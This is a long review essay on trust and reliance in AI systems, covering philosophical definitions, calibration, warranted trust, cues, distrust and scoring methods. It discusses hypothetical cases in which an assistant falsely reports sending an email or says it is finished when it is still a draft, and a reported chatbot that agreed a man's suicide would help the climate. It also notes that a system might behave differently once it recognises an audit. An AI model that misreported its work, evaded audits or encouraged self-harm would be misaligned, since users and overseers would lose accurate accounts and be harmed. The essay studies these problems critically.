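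On this account, an engineer can call a bridge untrustworthy without supposing that it wishes anyone ill. Kelp and Simion add that talk of betrayal by a machine may not be absurd. They suggest that people who merely rely on something predict what it will do, while people who trust it also think it ought to do it. A patient can expect a diagnostic system to find tumours in that second sense, because finding them is what it ought to do.

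This account has the most trouble with systems whose function is bad for their users. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, and Rune Nyrup both objected that the account is too permissive. Carter's example was that if the function of YouTube's recommendation system is to keep people watching, it might do this perfectly while promoting conspiracy theories, and would then count as highly trustworthy under this account.

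Kelp and Simion reply that the system would be trustworthy only at keeping people watching. They compare it to a gang member who swiftly carries out a killing his boss ordered. The killing is abhorrent, but he is a trustworthy gang member. The reply is consistent, but it does not tell the viewer whether he should count on the system as the company can. His position is closer to the victim's than to the boss's. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) argues that distrust is justified where people have good reason to believe that others are using a system against their interests.

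AI assistants could raise the same problem. If companies keep the versions that users enjoy most, those versions continue to exist partly because they please users. An assistant that told the tenant her weak case was strong might then be meeting an obligation that comes with its function.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether a tool can have the kind of obligations that trustworthiness requires. Saying that a knife ought to cut sets a standard for a good knife, but it does not imply that the knife owes the cook anything.

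### Trusting the people behind the system

A commuter who crosses a bridge also depends on the engineers who designed it and the inspectors who check it, and they do have motives and commitments. Nguyen describes a proposal by Sanford Goldberg that when a phone fails its owner, the owner's sense of betrayal is really directed at the manufacturer. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) call this trust in a derived sense. In *Network of AI and trustworthy*, Song (2023) argues that a trustworthy AI requires reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. This approach keeps the critics' definition of trust and largely accepts their conclusion about the machine itself.

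Nguyen objects that trust in a thing is often separate from trust in its maker. Climbers deciding whether to use an old rope want to know what has happened to it since it left the factory, not whether the manufacturer meant well. Makers also may not fully understand or control what they have built, as with many machine learning systems. A well-meaning developer can release an assistant that behaves in ways nobody intended, so users may have good reason to trust the developer but little reason to trust the assistant.

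A hospital is a harder case, because patients seldom know the staff. Manzini and colleagues describe a view in which a patient entering an unfamiliar hospital has *confidence* rather than trust. She has no beliefs about the staff's motives, but she expects professional norms, certificates and laws to make them look after her. This is close to what McKnight and colleagues call structural assurance. On Jones's broader notion of a will, she might also trust the hospital as an organisation.

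The patient has some reason to extend her confidence to an AI system that reads scans if the hospital tests it, supervises it and takes responsibility for its errors. The tenant using an assistant at home has less reason for confidence, because a company made the assistant but no professional reviews the answer it gives her.

Kelp and Simion point out that good people and reliable machines do not guarantee a trustworthy network. A hospital could have kind staff and accurate equipment, but its booking rules could still make patients from one poor district wait longest. Those patients should not trust the hospital to treat them fairly. This is a serious problem for Song's proposal, which needs a condition on how the network as a whole treats people.

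### Uncertainty and the feeling of trust

Manzini and colleagues also question whether "reliance" is the right word for what people do with AI. They associate reliability with law-like regularity, which is often hard to find in AI systems. These systems are complex and opaque, learn from data, and sometimes behave in ways their users or developers did not intend. Trust, by contrast, always involves uncertainty, since people need it less when they have more evidence. Manzini and colleagues think the concept of trust can apply to AI because people's dealings with it are uncertain. They accept that AI systems have no inner motives and cannot truly betray anyone, and they tie justified trust to competence and to alignment with the user's interests.

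But uncertainty is not enough for trust. Mayer and colleagues' farmer is uncertain about the rain but does not trust it. An assistant's unpredictability does not rule out reliance either, because relying on something, in Holton's sense, only means acting on the supposition that it will work. If an assistant is unpredictable, the natural conclusion is that people should rely on it less. The appeal to uncertainty works better with Lee and See's definition of trust, which mentions uncertainty but not goodwill, though a philosopher who thinks trust needs goodwill will reject that definition.

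The same paper also notes that many users know they are not dealing with a moral agent and still experience the relationship as one of trust. Manzini and colleagues think that philosophers who call this a mistake are disregarding important evidence.

Ordinary language partly supports them. A survey in *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025) asked Africans what trust meant to them. Ninety-nine answers described trust in some person or thing, while only 29 referred solely to humans. One respondent described trust as believing that a person is good, honest and harmless, or that a thing is "safe and reliable". The respondent used the same word for both but expected goodness only of the person, which is nearly the distinction Baier drew.

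People's experience can show that they trust something, but not that their trust is appropriate, just as someone can be terrified of a harmless spider. In *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, Stamatiou and Karakonstantis explain why voice assistants would make users feel trust whether or not the assistants deserved it. The assistants do so many things through one simple interface that users find it hard to say exactly what they are relying on them for. They also talk somewhat like people, which encourages users to take the participant stance, and they give answers without indicating how sure they are. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis conclude that users should rely on voice assistants but not trust them.

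Part of the disagreement comes from the word "can". Manzini and colleagues have good evidence that people can trust AI, in the sense that some people do. Hatherley and the other critics deny that people can trust it appropriately. Both may be right. The user's attitude would still matter even if philosophers wouldn't call it trust, because a user who confides in an assistant as she would in a friend can be harmed.

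### An assistant that misreports what it did

Suppose the tenant asks her assistant to email a formal demand to her landlord before a deadline. The assistant tells her it has sent the email, but it has not, and she misses the deadline. She will probably feel that it lied to her, but it is not clear that she can complain of anything more than a faulty product.

In November 2026, Nejati-Mehr and colleagues defined an honest act as one that gives another person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together, and a dishonest act as one that gives that person objective reasons for distrust. The reasons are objective in that a fully informed and well-meaning bystander would consider them when advising that person, even if that person didn't know about them.

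This definition also covers true statements that mislead. In an old story, persecutors looking for St Athanasius met him rowing on a river and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He replied, "Not far away", and rowed past them. His answer was true but left out what they needed to know. An assistant could mislead the tenant in the same way by telling her that the email to her landlord was finished without saying that it was still in her drafts folder.

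Nejati-Mehr and colleagues follow Hawley's account of trust, and add that trusting someone is one way of treating them as a person. So an assistant can be honest or dishonest only if it is appropriate to treat it as a person. If it is not, the false report about the email is a malfunction, like a fax machine printing a confirmation for a page it never sent.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues take no position on whether an AI system could ever be a person, but they argue that developers should be consistent. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a "Scientist AI" that would be safe partly because it is honest and partly because it has no agency. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think that personhood requires agency, so on their account such a system could be neither honest nor dishonest, and its designers should call it reliable instead, as they would a calculator. Anthropic describes its model Claude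 in personal terms, so it can consistently ask Claude to be honest, though it may be wrong to treat Claude that way.

The conclusion holds only if trust requires something like a person. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues acknowledge that if Simion and Kelp are right about obligations, honesty could apply to a Scientist AI as well. Keeping a separate word for some false reports is also useful in practice. One assistant might tell the tenant that it sent the email because it relied on a false delivery confirmation from the mail program. Another might say the same thing when its own record shows that it never tried. Calling both assistants unreliable hides this difference, which matters to anyone trying to fix them. Researchers can detect it by comparing what an assistant reports with its record, without deciding whether the assistant is a person.

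Even for speakers who can be honest, what honesty requires depends on their role. A lawyer who keeps quiet in court about facts that would hurt her client is not being dishonest, although she might be if she withheld the same facts outside that role. A teacher who privately rejects evolution can honestly teach it in class, where her job is to present what the evidence supports. If she made the same claims to a friend who wanted to know what she believed, she would be deceiving him.

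AI assistants have no settled role. People use them as friends, research assistants, legal advisers, doctors and therapists, and may switch between these within a conversation. When a tenant asks an assistant whether she has a good case, she may want the encouragement a friend would give or the list of weaknesses a lawyer would give. Hawley's account ties trust to commitments, and many commitments come with a person's role. So even if an assistant could have commitments, it would often be unclear which ones the tenant was entitled to count on.

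Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that this confusion can have serious consequences. They discuss a Belgian man, worried about climate change, who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot that had agreed his death would reduce his carbon footprint. They think a professor might honestly discuss such a claim in an ethics seminar, whereas a friend would ask why the question had come up and a therapist might refuse to answer it. An AI system has to infer from the conversation which role the person needs, and it may get this wrong.

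### Consequences for experiments on trust

Philosophers mean different things by trust, so researchers need to establish what their participants mean by it. Someone who agrees that "I trust this assistant" may think that it rarely makes mistakes or that it wishes her well. She may also be thinking of the company that makes it, or may have stopped questioning its answers. A study that finds high trust in an assistant's accuracy is not evidence that users believe in its goodwill.

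Researchers could also test philosophers' claims about betrayal by having an assistant fail at a task, then asking participants whether they felt disappointed or wronged, and by whom. If Nguyen is right, the strongest reactions should come from people who had stopped checking the assistant's work. Holton's account suggests they should come from people who had treated it as a person. If most participants blamed the company, that would support Goldberg. The experiment would help show which attitude people have, but not whether that attitude is appropriate.

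In the process plant experiments, researchers treated it as an effect of trust when operators monitored the automation less. If trust is an unquestioning attitude, as in Nguyen's account, reduced monitoring may be closer to a direct sign of trust. A researcher who used monitoring to measure trust could not use the same data to show that trust reduces monitoring.

Many practical questions are the same whichever side is right. The tenant needs to know how often the assistant's legal answers are correct, and whether it has really sent the emails it reports sending. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, joins a debate between Baron and Fan over whether good past performance can justify trust in AI systems that nobody can explain. Past performance would matter just as much to someone deciding whether to rely on the system. *Misplaced trust and distrust* classifies cases of misplaced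 trust and distrust in medical AI without first defining trust. An operator can also have too much or too little faith in a pump for what it can do, whether that attitude counts as trust or only as confidence.

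## Appropriate trust: the right level for the right reasons

A researcher who says that an operator trusts a pump too much has to compare the operator's trust with how well the pump works. Many researchers call trust *appropriate* when the two match. But a person's trust can be right on average but wrong for every task she uses the system for, or right only by luck.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

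Lee and See draw the comparison as a graph. The horizontal axis shows how capable the automation is, and the vertical axis shows how much the person trusts it. A diagonal line marks the points where trust equals capability. *Calibration* is how closely a person's trust matches the automation's capability. Points above the line represent overtrust, which can lead to *misuse*, where people rely on automation for something it cannot do. Points below it represent undertrust, which can lead to *disuse*, where people reject automation that would have helped them.

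*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor when a wide range of capability corresponds to a narrow range of trust. Suppose a woman uses three assistants that are right 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the time, and she estimates their accuracy at 68, 70 and 72 per cent. She is perfectly calibrated for the middle one, but she barely distinguishes the best from the worst. A man who estimates their accuracy at 30, 50 and 70 per cent has good resolution, because his trust rises as fast as their accuracy, but he undertrusts all of them by 20 points.

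*Specificity* is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part or moment rather than to the system as a whole. With high *functional* specificity, a person trusts each function of a machine according to how well that function works. With high *temporal* specificity, her trust changes from moment to moment with the machine's capability. For example, if an automated car drives worse in the wet, she trusts it less when it starts to rain.

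The Royal Majesty officers' trust in their GPS receiver had low temporal specificity. The GPS data was wrong for only about 0.1 per cent of the time they had used the receiver, so their trust matched its long-run record almost exactly, but not its performance on the voyage when it failed.

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveys 96 publications on attempts to calibrate people's trust. People generally trusted reliable systems more than unreliable ones, but in some studies they trusted the unreliable systems too much and the reliable ones too little, as poor resolution would produce. They were also slow to notice changes. In one experiment, a system that fell from perfect reliability to 80 per cent seemed less reliable to people than one that had been at 80 per cent all along. Functional specificity was also imperfect,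 since a single inaccurate system could lower people's trust in similar but unrelated systems.

People who trust readily can still be well calibrated. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of failures when the automation's reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. In research on trust between people, those who were generally more trusting were better at predicting who deserved trust. Trusting people may adjust their trust more readily, though Lee and See offer this only as an idea worth testing.

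### Right on average, wrong on each task

Suppose the tenant's assistant is right on 95 per cent of arithmetic questions, such as how much interest her landlord owes on the deposit, but on only 65 per cent of requests for a court case that supports her. She asks both kinds of question equally often, so the assistant is right 80 per cent of the time overall. If she expects it to be right 80 per cent of the time on each kind, her trust is perfectly calibrated on average, but she undertrusts its arithmetic and overtrusts its legal citations by 15 percentage points each.

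As a result, she misses errors she could have caught. Out of 200 answers, half sums and half citations, 5 sums and 35 citations are wrong. Suppose she has time to check 100 answers and spots every error in those she checks. Because she trusts both kinds equally, she checks 50 of each and finds, on average, 20 of the 40 errors. If she knew how the tasks differed, she would check all 100 citations, find 35 errors and miss only the 5 in the sums. Her average trust and workload would be the same in both cases.

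Even her average is right only if the mix of questions stays the same. If the dispute goes to court and nine in ten of her questions become requests for citations, the assistant's overall accuracy falls to 68 per cent. Her 80 per cent is then too high on average as well, even though the assistant has not changed.

Accuracy also varies among citations. A figure of 65 per cent could combine 90 per cent for famous cases with 40 per cent for obscure ones. Lee and See allow trust to attach to a whole system, a function, a sub-function or a mode, but give no rule for how fine the division should be. A user can sensibly stop dividing when a finer distinction would no longer change what she does. She ultimately wants to know whether the answer in front of her is right, but that is a question about relying on single pieces of advice.

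Her trust is easy to compare with the assistant's accuracy because both are percentages, but most experiments have no common scale for the two. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, researchers most often give one group a reliable system and another group an unreliable one, then check whether the first group trusts its system more. If the groups average 5.5 and 4.5 on a seven-point scale, people can tell the systems apart, but we can't tell whether 4.5 is too much trust in the unreliable one. This method therefore tests something close to resolution but doesn't measure calibration.

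Some researchers work out how much a person should rely on a system and compare that with how much she does. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could hand some over to an automated aid. The researchers could use the aid's reliability and the rewards for speed and accuracy to classify handing over 18 images as overtrust and handing over 10 as undertrust, although this method strictly measures reliance rather than trust.

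### Trust in a stated contract

Suppose the tenant comes to trust the citations at 65 per cent. She may have looked up twenty of them and found thirteen correct, in which case further checks would lower her trust if the assistant got worse. Or she may have settled on 65 per cent because the website looked slightly amateurish. Her level of trust is the same either way, but in the second case it isn't based on the accuracy of the citations.

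Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define trust in a way that separates these cases. They call what the user trusts the system to do a *contract*. A contract can be explicit or implicit, and it need not concern accuracy. For example, a user may trust a system to keep her data private or not to discriminate by race. The system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it. The user trusts the system to that contract if she believes it can do so and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. The idea of a contract comes from Hawley's account of trust as relying on commitments, but here the system needs only the capability, and any obligation falls on its developer.

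Even trust in a system's accuracy can be warranted for some cases and not others. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right half the time, no better than chance, on a yes-or-no question such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. Suppose an explanation shows that the model is right for 80 per cent of salaried applicants and 20 per cent of self-employed ones (these figures are invented). A loan officer who learns this can trust the model with salaried applicants, even though it has not improved, because she now knows where it is likely to be right.

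Like functional specificity, contracts imply that a single overall level of trust means little. Jacovi and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who was sure that his word processor would handle simple documents and equally sure that it would crash on long ones. Contracts also divide trust within a single function. An assistant that answers a medical question correctly and then sells the question to an advertiser has kept one contract and broken another.

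In this account, trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and *unwarranted* otherwise. Suppose a user trusts a system because it has an attractive interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together, because well-funded companies tend to build both. But the interface does not make the model accurate, and her trust would not change if the model got worse behind the same interface. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is excellent.

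A system's trustworthiness can lead people to trust it in two ways. *Intrinsic* trust comes from seeing that the system reasons as the user thinks it should, as when a doctor supports a diagnosis by citing respected studies. *Extrinsic* trust comes from results, as when a doctor has a long record of correct diagnoses. Someone who cannot recognize good reasoning about housing law cannot gain intrinsic trust, however clearly the assistant explains its reasoning. The tenant therefore has to rely on results. Test results help her only if the test questions resemble hers, so a high score on contract law is weak evidence that the assistant will answer her questions about deposits correctly.

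Jacovi and colleagues propose a test for warranted trust. Researchers measure how much people trust a system, change how trustworthy it is, for instance by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right, and then measure trust again. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted. If researchers secretly cut the assistant's accuracy on citations from 65 to 40 per cent, trust should fall for the tenant who looks citations up but stay the same for the one who judges by the website.

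The result depends on whether users can find out about the change. Without feedback, participants in the study by Jones and colleagues did not follow a good model more often than a bad one. This test could not distinguish a careful user who had no way of checking from a careless one. Someone who trusts an assistant because of a published evaluation would also fail, unless the researchers published new results after changing the system. So the test can more easily show that trust is warranted than that it is not.

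Trust can also change in the right direction and still be at the wrong level. If the tenant's trust falls from 95 to 90 per cent when accuracy falls from 65 to 40 per cent, the assistant's trustworthiness affects her trust somewhat, but she still overtrusts it by 50 percentage points. Jacovi and colleagues note that some researchers use "calibrated" to mean warranted. It is better to keep the two terms separate, because trust can have either property without the other.

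Distrust is likewise warranted if the system's inability to keep a contract causes it. An explanation that leads people to distrust a bad model has therefore succeeded. Research on explainable AI often aims simply to raise trust, which is a mistake by this standard.

### Cues to trustworthiness

Users cannot see a system's trustworthiness directly, so they judge it from what Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, call *trustworthiness cues*. A cue is any information in a system that contributes to a user's judgement of whether to trust it, such as the system's answers, a test score, a description of how it works, or the look of the interface.

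People sometimes examine cues carefully, but when they lack the knowledge or motivation to do so, they use rules of thumb. A user who sees a regulator's certificate may reason that the authorities know best, which is often sensible. Other rules have little justification. Some people seem to assume that a system that can explain itself must be competent, whatever the explanation contains. This would account for the result of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct.

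Liao and Sundar set three conditions for a good cue. The company must use it truthfully, it must reflect something about the system's trustworthiness, and it must lead the intended users to about the right level of trust. An invented accuracy score fails the first condition, and an elegant layout fails the second. An honest explanation fails the third if beginners mistake it for proof of competence, though it might work well for experts.

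Irrelevant cues can strongly influence trust. When B. J. Fogg surveyed 2,500 people about what they noticed in judging websites, they mentioned the look of the design most often. Wischnewski and colleagues also class human-likeness and reputation as sources of unwarranted trust, because neither affects how reliable a system is. That is right about human-likeness, but a reputation can be evidence of reliability without affecting it, just as a thermometer shows a room's temperature without changing it. Trust based on reputation is at least partly warranted if the reputation comes from people who have checked the system's work rather than from advertising, because such a reputation will eventually suffer when the work gets worse.

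Some cues are easy to fake because they take little effort to produce. Any company can put "98% accurate" on its website. Liao and Sundar use evolutionary biology to explain which cues are harder to fake. Animals have reasons to deceive one another, so the signals that remain informative tend to be ones that require more resources than an animal without the advertised quality has. By analogy, they recommend "expensive" cues, such as thorough documentation, a long record of good audits, and certification by an established review board.

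However, an expensive cue is not necessarily informative. A rich company with a poor model can afford a beautiful display of how the model works, while a small company with a good model may not be able to pay for an audit, a disadvantage that Liao and Sundar acknowledge. In the biological theory, a signal is informative because it is harder to produce for those who lack the quality. An audit would be just as useful if it were free, because bad systems would still fail it.

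False cues mislead users most when users cannot check them. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a study by Rechkemmer and colleagues in which participants received false information about a system's reliability. Participants soon disregarded it and relied on the performance they saw. The tenant seldom finds out which answers were right, so a false accuracy score is more likely to mislead them.

### Justified trust in an assistant and its developer

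An AI assistant can perform well and still serve someone else's interests. Manzini and colleagues, who all worked at Google or Google DeepMind, therefore argue that users place trust in both the assistant and its developer. They consider whether each is competent and whether it is *aligned*, meaning that its aims fit the user's values and interests. Alignment in this sense combines benevolence and integrity from Mayer and colleagues' model.

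In this account, an assistant deserves trust if it can do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with the user. This requires its developer to have the skill to make it capable, and the skill, motives and commitments to make it aligned.

Trust can go wrong in several ways. A user may overestimate what an assistant can do because of marketing, or underestimate it because she remembers an older version. She may assume that a developer knows how to make a medical assistant safe when the developer has never consulted doctors. An assistant may also be accidentally misaligned by a developer who wanted to help. Manzini and colleagues imagine one trained on an online forum where people without medical training discuss their symptoms, so its advice sounds convincing but is unsafe.

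In another of their examples, a user thinks of her assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her, but the developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access to its users. The assistant works as its developer intended, and her bookings would be correct, so checking them for errors would not reveal the favouritism.

To help users judge such things, Manzini and colleagues call for evidence at three levels. In *design*, developers should test the assistant throughout development and study which features lead people to misjudge it. In *organisational practice*, they should publish documentation, set up internal review bodies and employ separate teams to look for faults, because a complex assistant can behave unexpectedly once many people use it. In *third-party governance*, regulators, auditors and standards bodies should check the developers' claims.

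Developers have interests of their own, so outside checks are needed. Manzini and colleagues mention the tobacco companies that misled customers about smoking, and Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that reduced emissions during official tests. The Volkswagen case shows that third-party testing can also fail if a company can recognise the test. An auditor of the holiday assistant would need to see how it ranks hotels when it does not detect the audit.

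Manzini and colleagues point out that calling trust "justified" can mean either that the trustor has good evidence that the trustee is trustworthy or that the trustee really is trustworthy. The second is what ultimately matters, but people can act only on the evidence they have. A user who reads a favourable audit has good reason to trust an assistant, even if it later emerges that the company deceived the auditor and her trust was mistaken.

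Such evidence can support institution-based trust only if it reaches users in a form they can use. The tenant may not understand a long technical report, even if it satisfies a regulator.

### The case for distrust

*Healthy distrust in AI systems* challenges the assumption that people ought to trust a system once it meets the right requirements. Its main example is a program that estimates a person's risk of many illnesses, which an insurance company uses to raise premiums or refuse cover. Even if independent agencies have certified the program as accurate and fair, a customer has reason to distrust it. The company profits when the program overestimates her risk, and better design would not remove that motive. She also cannot see how the program reaches its scores, and she may think that no machine should make this kind of decision.

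The example is hard to describe with definitions based only on the system, because the same program could be welcome in a doctor's surgery. Contracts make it easier. The customer may trust the program to estimate risk but distrust the insurer to use the estimate fairly. This also helps explain why *Healthy distrust in AI systems* holds that trust and distrust of one system can coexist. They need not be opposite ends of one scale if they concern different things.

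Distrust differs from a lack of trust. According to Jacovi and colleagues, a person who distrusts a system believes that it may not act in her interest. She can lack trust in a system without believing this, for example because she has never heard of it.

The customer's distrust is well founded if the insurer overcharges people. If it doesn't, she is mistaken about this company, though reasonably so given what she knows. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* regards a motive to overcharge as a good reason for distrust even if the company does not overcharge anyone. Her distrust at least responds to something relevant, since it would weaken if the company no longer profited from high scores. Refusing to use anything with "AI" in its name is not healthy distrust, because that change would not affect it.

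Distrust can also do harm, which may fall on the people least able to bear it. Manzini and colleagues worry that older people and communities harmed by earlier technologies may be especially likely to refuse assistants that would have served them well. People in those communities may have excellent reasons for their distrust and still be worse off because of it. Telling them to trust more would not address those reasons, but evidence from someone other than the developer might.

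### Rival definitions and two hard cases

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) examined 65 papers published between 2012 and mid-2022 and found no agreed definition of appropriate trust. Some papers define it as a match between how well a system works and how well the user thinks it works. Others define it by whether the user's beliefs about the system's trustworthiness are true or justified. Others calculate it from behaviour, for instance as the share of tasks on which the user followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice, which again measures reliance.

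The same term can also have several meanings. One paper in the review uses "warranted trust" for a match between real and perceived capability, which most researchers call calibration, while Jacovi and colleagues use it for trust with the right cause. Mehrotra and colleagues sort the terms by whether they describe beliefs, intentions or actions. They define trust as appropriate when a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness, and calibrated trust as also involving correction over time. They accept that trust can be appropriate without being warranted, as when a shopper trusts a trustworthy website because it looks professional.

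Most of the definitions Mehrotra and colleagues found cover only what a system can do. They think researchers have neglected integrity and benevolence. An example with two hypothetical users shows why this matters.

The first, Lena, trusts an assistant's legal citations at 95 per cent because it writes in a calm, scholarly tone. The citations happen to be right 95 per cent of the time, and the company that made the assistant is honest. The second, Omar, uses the holiday assistant that favours hotels that pay. He trusts it to make bookings correctly, and it nearly always does. He also wrongly trusts it to choose whatever suits him best, because the developer has hidden the payments and published a convincing promise to put customers first.

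| Standard for good trust | Lena, right by luck | Omar, misled by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Trust matches the system's performance | Meets it | Meets it for correct bookings |
| Trustworthiness causes the trust (Jacovi and colleagues) | Fails | Meets it for correct bookings if his trust comes from their record; fails for choosing in his interest |
| The user has good evidence (Manzini and colleagues' first sense) | Fails | May meet it, because the deception was good |
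| Assistant and developer really are trustworthy (their second sense) | Meets it | Fails |

Lena's trust is at the right level, and for now it does her no harm. Jacovi and colleagues say that unwarranted trust in a trustworthy model will not be betrayed, but this holds only while the model stays the same. If the company replaces it with a cheaper version that writes in the same tone but gets only 65 per cent of citations right, Lena will go on trusting it as if it got 95 per cent right. AI assistants change like this often, and the cause of a user's trust largely determines whether its level will still be right after the next update.

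Omar's case shows a weakness in the idea of contracts. Someone has to state the relevant contract, and he never thought to ask whether hotels were paying. A researcher who tested only the accuracy of his bookings would conclude that his trust was appropriate. Jacovi and colleagues also exclude trust in the developer from their definition. They treat it as trust between people, to which their notion of "warranted" does not apply. They can still say that the assistant breaks a contract requiring it to serve Omar's interests, but they have less to say about his trust in the company's promise.

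Manzini and colleagues' account addresses Omar's problem directly, since the developer's interests conflict with his. Liao and Sundar would add that the company's promise was an untruthful cue that was easy to make. Neither account would have helped Omar before he booked, because he had no sign that anything was wrong, but a habit of healthy distrust might have. If the assistant was free, he could have asked how its developer made money and whether anyone outside the company had looked at how it chose hotels.

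## Appropriate reliance: telling right advice from wrong

The tenant may know that 65 per cent of her assistant's legal citations are correct without knowing whether the one on her screen is correct. Her trust is calibrated, but she could still copy an invented case into her letter or delete a genuine one. *Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, because the person can tell which it is. Researchers can observe this behaviour directly, but they disagree about how to score it and about what a person should do when she cannot tell whether the advice is right.

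### From misuse to over-reliance

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described misuse and disuse as opposite failures in using automation. The Royal Majesty officers' overreliance on GPS was misuse, and the paper mill operators' rejection of automated controllers was disuse. These terms suit machines that people leave on or off for long periods.

Each time an AI adviser answers, its user can accept or reject the advice. *Over-reliance* is accepting advice that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting advice that is right. A radiologist could do both within an hour with the same AI scan reader. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that people over-rely when they hand over a decision they should have kept. People seldom over-rely on purpose. For example, a group of lawyers filed a court brief without knowing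 that a language model had invented six of the cases in it.

Researchers often explain over-reliance by *automation bias*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Automation bias can lead people to over-rely on a system by acting on its bad advice or by missing a problem it failed to flag. For example, a radiologist might overlook a tumour because the scan reader marked nothing.

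### Answering twice

If a doctor and an AI system give the same wrong diagnosis, the system may have misled her, or she may have made the mistake on her own. Researchers tell these cases apart with a design borrowed from studies of human advice, in which a *judge* makes the decision and an *advisor* only recommends. The judge answers alone, sees the advice, and then answers again.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used this design to study how 200 people spot fake hotel reviews. Each participant read 16 reviews, half of them fake, and judged each one before and after seeing the AI's advice. The AI normally classified 86 per cent of reviews correctly, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right exactly half the time. This gave them plenty of wrong advice to study, but made the AI no more accurate than chance on the reviews participants saw.

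Outside the laboratory, people often see the advice first, or ask for it because they have no answer of their own. Someone who has already committed to an answer may think harder about the advice, or may just defend that answer. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, some participants saw a defendant's case together with an AI system's prediction of whether the defendant would be re-arrested, while others made their own prediction before seeing the system's. The two groups were about equally accurate. However, Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed the data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) and found that the best achievable scores differed between the groups, so the groups may have differed in how well they used the advice despite their similar accuracy.

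### Three ways of scoring the answers

A person's first answer, the advice they receive and their final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, 20 of which had people answer both before and after seeing the advice. It identifies three ways of scoring these patterns.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
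|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
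| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view of reliance compares only the AI's advice with the person's final answer. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024), its main weakness is that it cannot distinguish people who relied on the AI from people who would have given the same answer anyway.

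Schemmer and colleagues proposed the appropriateness view to fix this. They score only the cases in which the first answer and the advice disagree, because agreement gives no evidence of whose judgement the person followed. They then calculate two ratios:

*Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice*

*Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice*

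Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell right advice from wrong would score 1 on each.

The dominance view comes from Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, who wanted to measure how strongly an AI system sways decisions, for better or worse. Some of its labels are confusing. "Beneficial over-reliance", for example, means correcting a mistake by following right advice, which is not excessive in any ordinary sense. Its measures are odds ratios, such as this one for automation bias:

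*Automation bias = [a ÷ (N − a)] ÷ [b ÷ (N − b)]*

Here *a* is the number of right answers that people gave up for wrong advice, *b* is the number they kept despite wrong advice, and *N* is the number of tasks. A value above 1 means people who were given wrong advice gave up right answers more often than they kept them. A matching ratio compares the wrong answers people kept despite right advice with those they corrected. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, call this second ratio *self-anchoring bias*.

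### A doctor reads 100 scans

Suppose a doctor decides whether each of 100 scans shows a fracture, then sees an AI system's verdict on each one and can change her answer. She never changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

| Before she sees the advice | Scans | What she does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 48 | Keeps her answer | 48 |
| Only the AI is right | 32 | Switches in 24 | 24 |
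| Only the doctor is right | 12 | Holds firm in 3 | 3 |
| Both are wrong | 8 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

She ends with 75 right answers. She would have got 60 alone and 80 by always following the AI. If she had sided with whoever was right each time they disagreed, she would have got 92.

Under the traditional view, she over-relied on 17 of the 20 scans where the AI was wrong, or 85 per cent. The appropriateness view leaves out eight of these because she had made the mistake before she saw the advice. Her relative AI reliance is 24 out of 32, or 0.75, and her relative self-reliance is 3 out of 12, or 0.25. The dominance ratios are about 3.2 for automation bias and 0.28 for self-anchoring bias. She often gave up a right answer after seeing wrong advice, on nine scans, but she corrected a wrong answer after seeing right advice on 24.

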